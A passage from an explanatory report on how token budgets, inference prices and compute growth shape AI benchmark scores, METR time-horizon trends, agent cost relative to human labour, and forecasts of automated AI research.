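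Some of these gains would be hard to get in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. A user with an open question usually has nobody to give that feedback.

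Results also depend on how the evaluator divides the budget. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, and counting a success if any of them worked, raised the solve rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Ten short attempts beat one long one once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and about 9 million on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs more work before it can succeed.

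In a task-by-task analysis of six benchmarks, including one set of hacking tests, newer models solved more tasks on all six, were more reliable on five and used fewer tokens per solution on four. Progress has therefore involved more than getting the same results with fewer tokens, and a test with a low token limit can miss part of it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the limit also affects how fast models appear to improve at hacking. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A task that takes people ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

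### The falling price of a fixed score

If better methods and chips make models cheaper to run, the price of a given score should fall. For *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues took token prices between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived web pages and multiplied them by the tokens that each model used on a benchmark. A price per token alone would be misleading, because a reasoning model may charge little for each token and use a great many. They then fitted this equation:

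$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Since *t* is time, β<sub>2</sub> gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware |
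|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

The last two columns are meant to isolate algorithmic progress. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the faster fall in price among closed models to shrinking profit margins. Prices fell 2.5 times as fast across all models as among open ones on AIME, but only 1.15 times as fast on GPQA-Diamond.

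They then removed the effect of cheaper chips by assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43 and leaves about threefold a year. Their hardware source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would leave about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's more recent improvement rate of 49% a year leaves 3.1-fold, so the choice makes little difference.

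Which models are included affects the estimate more. When the sample covers every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score falls only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed fall in hardware costs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. The threefold estimate therefore describes the best-value models. It includes gains from better data and distillation as well as from new algorithms.

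How fast prices fall also depends on the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A forecast that a capability will become ten times cheaper within a year could be right for one level of performance and badly wrong for another.

In the same data, the odds of a right answer on GPQA-Diamond rose about 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only about twofold after controlling for price. On the logit scale, roughly half of the improvement came with higher spending. The share was about 15% on AIME and 20% on SWE-bench Verified, though the SWE-bench figure rests on 13 data points. Over the same period, matching an old score became cheaper, but the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as each new record required much more inference.

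### Where comparisons at equal cost go wrong

List prices can change even when the amount of computation doesn't. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than the $3.14 for its predecessor, Fable 5. But Anthropic had cut the price of reusing already processed text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. At the old price, a task would have cost about $5.16, 64% more than with Fable 5. The 20% increase is what matters to a customer, but someone studying how efficiently models use computation should ignore the discount. The discount doesn't affect token counts, but converting them into FLOP requires model sizes, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

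The price difference between two systems also depends on the type of task. In another comparison that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's overall score at about 40% of the cost per task, and its score on coding tests at about 60% of the cost.

Agents may also waste money because nobody has tuned them for a small budget. METR gave its NanoGPT agents constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better set-up to lower the cost considerably without changing the horizons much. Researchers also often read a whole curve from one long run, but an agent that expects to spend $10,000 may explore widely at first, so after $500 it may have achieved less than an agent that knew it had only $500. In its catalogue, METR therefore recommends telling both people and agents their budget in advance. McFadyen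 and colleagues also took their curves from long attempts, so the curves may understate what the models could do with a small budget.

Many scores were still rising at the token limit, which McFadyen and colleagues defined as gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This was true of all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the larger set of hacking tests. Scores that had levelled off may not have reached a ceiling. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and different tools or instructions might have got it further.

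A forecast can be hard to resolve if the model's score was still rising when the test ended. Suppose the forecast was that a model would score 70% by December, and the best test stopped at its token limit with the score at 65% and rising. If the forecast specified that limit, it is false. If it allowed any number of tokens, the test can't settle it, and someone has to pay for a longer run.

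## Is the growth in AI agents' task length bought with rising spending?

Forecasts of when AI agents will do work that takes people a day to a month often extend the trend in METR's time horizons. The trend shows the length of tasks that the best agents can complete half the time, but not what the work costs. If agents have improved mainly by using more and more computation for each hour of human work they replace, they might one day complete month-long tasks but still cost more than an engineer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in December 2025 that METR's data suggested this was happening.

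### How fast the horizons have grown

METR estimated in March 2025 that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run rate stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
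|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of the change came from the tasks rather than the models. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

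The doubling time seems less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

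Rising spending probably doesn't account for all of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart in 2025, and METR estimates their time horizons at 60 and 320 minutes, a doubling about every 113 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon is anywhere in METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes, the doubling time was between 76 and 182 days, still shorter than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

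Later values are much less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few remained that could show the limit of its abilities. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

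OpenAI's internal figures show growth continuing through October. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. The 46% also suggests a 50% horizon of only a few hours on OpenAI's own work, well below the 12 hours that METR measured for an older model on tidier tasks.

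### What METR spends to measure a horizon

METR wants to know the best a model can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord describes asking METR for its costs, expecting to plot them against release dates. METR explained that it runs each agent until performance levels off and doesn't worry about spending more than necessary. Its total spending on a model is sometimes barely enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more, so the totals can't be used to work out what it costs to reach each time horizon.

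METR sets a generous limit on the tokens a model can use. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, who works at METR, said that recent models had been allowed about 8 million tokens per run. He thought this was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert, even on the longer tasks. He didn't have exact figures, partly because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed.

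### Ord's hourly costs

Ord calculates what an agent costs per hour of human work. He divides the cost of running the agent on a task at its 50% horizon by the time the task takes a human. If running an agent costs $20 on a task that takes a human two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly the agent finishes.

He had reason to suspect this figure was rising. By his numbers, over seven years the number of parameters in models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If every parameter were used for every token, computation per task would have grown 400-million-fold, while task length grew only a few thousand-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Cheaper chips and more efficient models offset some of this, but the two growth figures don't show how much.

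For better evidence, Ord turned to a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results. It plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money spent per task, on logarithmic axes. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. People's costs stay close to such a line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

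Ord found where an agent is cheapest per hour, which he calls the sweet spot, by sliding a line of constant hourly cost across the chart until it just touched the agent's curve. He then looked at the cost near the end of the curve, where METR's headline value comes from. The line for human labor was at $120 an hour.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost near the full horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
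| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 | 33-fold |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) | 9-fold |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) | 9-fold |

By these figures, GPT-5 spends about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, which is about 25 times as much money for a task 2.7 times as long. A person would cost $90 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. At its full horizon, o3 would cost almost three times as much as a person and still fail half the time.

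Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and on the plateau. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, agents would become able to do a task long before it made sense to pay them for it, and the delay would grow.

### How much the chart can support

Ord warned that the cost estimates for OpenAI's models looked too high. METR had apparently based them on the price of an older model, o1, and the true costs might be several times lower. If they were five times lower, GPT-5's hourly cost at two hours would be $24 and o3's at its full horizon would be $70, both below the human rate. Grok 4's figures would not change.

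His figures also don't show hourly costs rising over time. He compared cost with horizon length and listed plotting cost against release date as future work. GPT-5 came out about four months after o3 and has a longer horizon, yet its hourly cost is about a third of o3's in both columns. If both models' prices were wrong by the same factor, that ratio would not change. Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, and Grok 4, from July 2025, have the same sweet-spot cost of $0.40. Much of the correlation between cost and horizon length could reflect OpenAI's models being expensive, or METR having overestimated their prices.

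The cost at the full horizon depends heavily on which point on the curve one treats as the full horizon. Ord puts the start of the plateau at the point where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If the curve kept that slope at lower budgets, accepting a horizon 20% shorter would cut the cost to about a tenth (0.8<sup>10</sup> is 0.11). The real saving would be smaller because the curve is steeper there, but a modest change in the chosen point can still change the hourly cost severalfold.

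The low-cost end of each curve has a different flaw. It is read from long runs, in which the agent wasn't working to a small budget. METR tells agents their token limit, so an agent with 8 million tokens has little reason to hurry. Some curves in Ord's chart jump at the very end because the model didn't submit its answer until then. The curves therefore understate what an agent could do on a small budget, and hourly costs calculated from them are too high.

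Ord has since described his result more cautiously. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he replied to a question about the cost of safety tests by writing that the limited METR data had given him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### Longer tasks and dearer work

The total cost of a task can rise because an agent is doing a bigger task, which would also have cost more in wages, or because it is spending more on a task of the same size. These have very different implications for automation. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes the two in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, 2026), reserving the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger share of what a person would cost.

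That share is the cost ratio. For an agent that spends *C* dollars on a task at its horizon *H*, with people earning *w* dollars an hour, it is

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{C}{w \times H}$$

If wages stay the same, the ratio rises only when *C* grows faster than *H*. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested testing this by comparing the doubling times of costs and horizons. With horizons doubling every 89 days, the cost of a task at the horizon would have to grow more than 17-fold a year for agents to become more expensive relative to people.

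Suppose an old model has a one-hour horizon and costs $6 per attempt, compared with $120 for a person. A new model has a ten-hour horizon, and the table gives two possible prices for it.

| | Old model | New model at $60 | New model at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost of a person | $120 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Cost ratio | 5% | 5% | 50% |

If the agent costs $60, the total cost has risen tenfold, but the agent still costs 5% as much as a person, and another tenfold step of the same kind would leave that ratio unchanged. If it costs $600, much of the gain may have come from spending a larger share of what a person would cost. That can't go on for long, because one more step like it would bring the agent to five times the cost of a person.

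Real cases can fall in between. If the $600 model could still do four-hour tasks when limited to 5% of human cost, its horizon would have grown fourfold at a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost, and another 2.5-fold through extra spending. On a logarithmic scale, 60% of the gain would remain under that limit.

Greenblatt expects that for tasks well within an agent's abilities, as for people, a task twice as long costs about twice as much. Beyond some length, he expects further spending to add less and less. A better model extends the range in which task length grows in proportion to spending. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, but the curves in his post use invented data, so they illustrate the idea without testing it.

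The distinction also helps in interpreting reports of soaring AI bills. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At Ord's $120 an hour, that would pay an engineer for 20 hours. The bill doesn't show how many hours of human work the agents replaced, which determines whether the money was well spent. A researcher who hands over more tasks, or bigger ones, will spend more even if every hour of work costs the same.

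### The trend with the cost ratio held down

In another analysis published in 2026, Redwood Research responded to Ord's concern by estimating the ratio of agent cost to human cost. It estimated that running an agent at its 50% horizon costs about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this ratio did not rise from one frontier model to the next. It also found that horizons still doubled about every three months when spending was capped at 1/32 of human cost. For a person paid $120 an hour, that cap is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $45 for a 12-hour task.

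The three-month doubling time under the limit is about the same as METR's 89 days for models since 2024, which was measured without such a limit. If higher cost ratios had produced half of the recent growth on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time under the limit would have been about six months. The two findings aren't independent, because a limit of 1/32, or 3.1%, hardly restricts an agent that already costs about 3%.

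The 3% estimate is far below the 100% that Ord's chart implies for GPT-5 at two hours. Most of the gap could come from a combination of OpenAI prices that were several times too high and a reading taken far along the plateau. Rein's impression that runs cost at most a tenth of an expert's pay also fits 3% better than 100%. The 3% is also uncertain because it depends on the human times. If those were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, the ratio could be as low as 1.3% or as high as 7%. But an error that affected all models equally would not create or hide a trend in the ratio.

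AISI found that hacking horizons grew more slowly under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, but a fixed limit becomes stricter as agents take on longer tasks. It allows 2.5 million tokens per hour of human work on a one-hour task and only 250,000 on a ten-hour task. The slower growth is therefore not evidence that the cost ratio has been rising.

The data therefore suggest that recent frontier agents can do longer software tasks at a roughly constant share of human cost. The best evidence is the growth in task length under the 1/32 limit. Ord was right that agents' total spending per task has grown, and that the last stretch of a model's horizon costs far more per hour than the earlier part. But the data don't support his stronger conclusion that unsustainable growth in inference compute partly explains METR's trend, at least for recent models.

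### Where rising costs could still matter

The same claim would be wrong for some other tests. Questions on a fixed benchmark don't get longer as scores improve. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the record holder rises, so the cost ratio rises too. Greenblatt thinks some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably came from spending much more relative to human cost.

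A low cost ratio doesn't make an agent's work almost free either, because at its 50% horizon it fails half the time. Suppose an employer tries the agent first and pays a person to do the task whenever it fails. With a cost ratio *r* and a success rate *p*, the average cost as a share of human cost is

$$r + (1 - p)$$

Trying the agent first saves money only if *r* is less than *p*. With a ratio of 3% and a success rate of 50%, the employer pays 53% of the human cost. If checking the agent's work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, the figure rises to 63%, and the checking costs more than the agent. With Ord's figure for GPT-5 at two hours, the employer would pay 150% of the human cost.

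Repeating an attempt doesn't always help. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Employers who need higher reliability may also see slower progress. METR's page describes the trends at 50% and 80% success as very similar. But commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the faster trend, noticed that growth in 80% horizons had returned to an earlier, slower rate after o3. Opus 4.6 was far above the trend at 50% but close to the straight line at 80%. The difference may be real, or the 50% value for Opus 4.6 may be too high. A constant cost ratio at 50% success doesn't establish what the same work costs at 80%.

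Wages are also an imperfect measure of value. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* doubted that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If finishing a large project is worth more per hour than many small ones, an employer might accept a higher cost ratio for long tasks.

A constant ratio up to about 12 hours also doesn't guarantee the same ratio for a month of work. A month of an engineer's time, at 160 hours and $120 an hour, costs $19,200, and 3% of that is $576. Rein told AXRP that he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to use more computation. METR's expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun show that hiring people can still be the better use of money at larger budgets. The limit of 1/32 applies only to running the agents, so growth in training compute may still be lengthening the horizons.

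## Forecasts that take future compute as an input

If more training compute has been lengthening AI agents' time horizons, a forecast of future horizons should depend on how much compute laboratories will have. The best-known forecast, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), does not. It started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assumed a doubling every 218 days. Eight doublings bring the horizon to about a month of work, 4.8 years after o1's release. The paper notes that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that AI doing AI research would speed it up, but the calculation includes neither.

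### Why past data fit both trends

A forecaster can plot horizons against time or against compute. Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year while horizons have doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Extending the plot against time gives the same 3.3-fold growth whatever happens to compute. In the plot against compute, horizons grow 1.8-fold with each doubling of compute, so they grow 3.3-fold a year if compute keeps doubling twice a year.

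While compute grows steadily, the date determines the amount of compute, so no statistical method can separate their effects. The calendar view and the compute view give different forecasts only when compute growth changes. If it slows to one doubling a year for the next three years, a one-hour horizon grows to 35 hours on the calendar view and 6 hours on the compute view.

### Predicting performance from smaller models

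Developers can vary compute independently of date by training models of several sizes with the same methods. OpenAI did this before it finished GPT-4. Its 2023 GPT-4 report describes fitting a curve to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

Test scores are harder to predict than loss. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated the relationship between score and compute to models with ten times as much compute. The predicted average over a set of difficult tasks was off by about 6 percentage points, and predictions for single tasks were off by about 18. A forecaster who knew next year's compute exactly could still badly mispredict the score on a particular benchmark.

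Such curves can also fail when methods change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of capability. On three of them, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Laboratories began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time, so the data don't show which change was responsible.

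Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be a more recent example. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the model's capability well above the earlier trend but guesses that its training took about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, roughly what the long-run trend in training compute implies. The guess is based on Anthropic's total supply of compute, and the model may still have used an unusually large amount by Anthropic's own standards.

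### From compute growth to horizon growth

Better methods don't have to be a separate cause, because finding them takes compute too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this idea. They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times a multiplier *A* for better methods:

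$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

Write *g* for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Methods improve through experiments. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation, where *E* is the compute spent on experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

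A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that methods grow at a rate proportional to *E*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>. If *E*<sup>λ</sup> grows faster than *A*<sup>β</sup>, this rate rises until the two grow equally fast, and then it stays constant. At that point β*g<sub>A</sub>* = λ*g<sub>E</sub>*, so

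$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

With compute growing as fast as it does now, half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate *g*, the equations combine to

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth as long as γ, β and λ stay the same. Horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates since 2019, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant.

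Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. If horizons double every seven months, they double about 0.86 times for each doubling of compute. At that ratio, if compute growth slows to twofold a year, horizons double only every 14 months.

| Yearly growth in compute | Horizons double every |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6 months |
| 4-fold | 7 months |
| 2.6-fold | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months |
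| 1.5-fold | 24 months |

The middle row is the past year's growth in total compute capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A laboratory's compute can grow faster than that only while its share of the world's chips is rising.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same methods, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute in each family, with the same slope in both.

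They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For the Llama models, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for those levels (R² = 0.906).

The points flattened at the top, where the largest models did worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained its Llama models on the same text regardless of their size, so the ratio of data to parameters varied across models. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. R² rose to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

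The adjusted slope is about 0.454, so doubling training compute with the same methods lengthens the horizon 1.37-fold. Quadrupling compute each year would lengthen horizons 1.9-fold a year, about half of the observed growth on a logarithmic scale. The other half must come from better methods, and the test does not show whether finding those methods depends on experimental compute. If researchers found good ideas with few experiments, compute growth could slow without a proportional slowdown in horizon growth.

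### One month of work in 2033

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays near its old rate until around 2028 and then slows.

If compute growth slows, agents are forecast to reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is currently shorter and more of its doublings fall in the slow period. For example, if the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, each doubling still needed when the slowdown begins adds seven months, so a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late and one eight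 doublings away arrives 56 months late.

For the same reason, the forecast is sensitive to its starting point. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings more. Agents would reach that in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, about when the projected slowdown begins. If they started from 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval, they would reach it in early 2029 without a slowdown. The 2033 date already looks too late, even if the proportional rule is right.

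By contrast, accounting for the flattening lengthens the projected delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, R² improved to 0.972 and the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

### What happens if AI does the research

The model's most debatable assumption is that only experimental compute limits the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out AI speeding up AI research by supplying more labour, and they present their forecast as conditional on it.

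They also tried adding human researchers, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI in which labour contributes about two-thirds of research input and compute one-third, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so horizons double about every 13 months instead of every 14. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons growing at their old pace. AI labour might grow that fast, although no company can hire people at that rate.

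Evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. On average, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier.

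An acceleration of this size surprised many forecasters. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave a median 8% chance.

The finding is hard to reconcile with proportional growth. Suppose Anthropic's index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and both kinds of compute had been growing fourfold a year. If λ/β is 0.95, the figure given by Whitfill and colleagues, experimental compute would have to grow about 50-fold a year to explain a 1.9-fold acceleration, or 17-fold to explain a 1.5-fold one. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. Because chips are getting cheaper, that means roughly sixfold growth in FLOP.

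AI labour is one possible explanation, and reinforcement learning is another. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons also grew faster in 2024 and 2025, without faster growth in compute, because laboratories were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their training budgets. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, laboratories can't keep expanding it faster than the total, so the post forecast that horizon growth would return to its old rate in 2026 or 2027.

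Outsiders can't check METR's explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

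### How the AI Futures Project models the feedback

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses a model that includes this feedback. It has nearly the same core as Whitfill and colleagues' model, with software efficiency *S* in place of *A* and research effort in place of *E*<sup>λ</sup>:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta} \times \text{research effort}$$

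AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats research effort as a combination of experimental compute, coding labour and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, a company needs compute to train models, to run experiments and to run the AI systems that do the coding. Automated coding helps less and less as programmers end up waiting for experiments, but better taste gets around this bottleneck by making each experiment more useful.

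Suppose compute stops growing and each doubling of *S* brings *m* doublings of research taste. Taste is then proportional to *S<sup>m</sup>*, and *S* grows at a rate proportional to *S*<sup>*m*−β</sup>. Progress keeps accelerating if *m* is larger than β and slows down if *m* is smaller. In Whitfill and colleagues' model *m* is zero, so progress with fixed compute always slows. Parameter values chosen by Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 38% chance that *m* was larger than β.

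The AI Futures model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute full automation would take. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally estimated the compute needed for this milestone by extending METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on AI revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

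A simple version of the method based on programmers' speed needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were a twofold speedup in August 2026, a 20-fold speedup for an Automated Coder, and five months for the part of the speedup above 1 to double. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date for an Automated Coder is May 2028. The horizon, revenue and speedup methods gave similar dates in the full model.

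### The November 2026 update

Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. METR's report then led to a much larger revision. METR estimated that the pace of progress had nearly doubled and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

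All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The update gives dates from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
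| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in employees' reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods extend recent growth in taste, automation or productivity over calendar time without accounting for how much compute Anthropic will have, so they share the weakness of the original horizon forecast. They also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they could underestimate the pace of progress.

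The full model does track compute, but it gives February 2027 only after Lifland and colleagues discard every simulation that doesn't match the 1.7 estimate. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, less than 4% of simulations remain. If the model's equations are wrong, the remaining simulations may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons and predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the original error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

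Some other forecasters accept the direction of the change but think it went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, which matters because the feedback depends on AI improving at that research. From June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Even full automation may not remove every limit. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that adding more AI researchers in parallel can't always speed up research.

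The evidence from Anthropic counts against the view that progress over the past year was strictly proportional to compute. It is much weaker support for the claim that each improvement will now bring the next one sooner, because a temporary gain in methods would explain one year of faster growth almost as well.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

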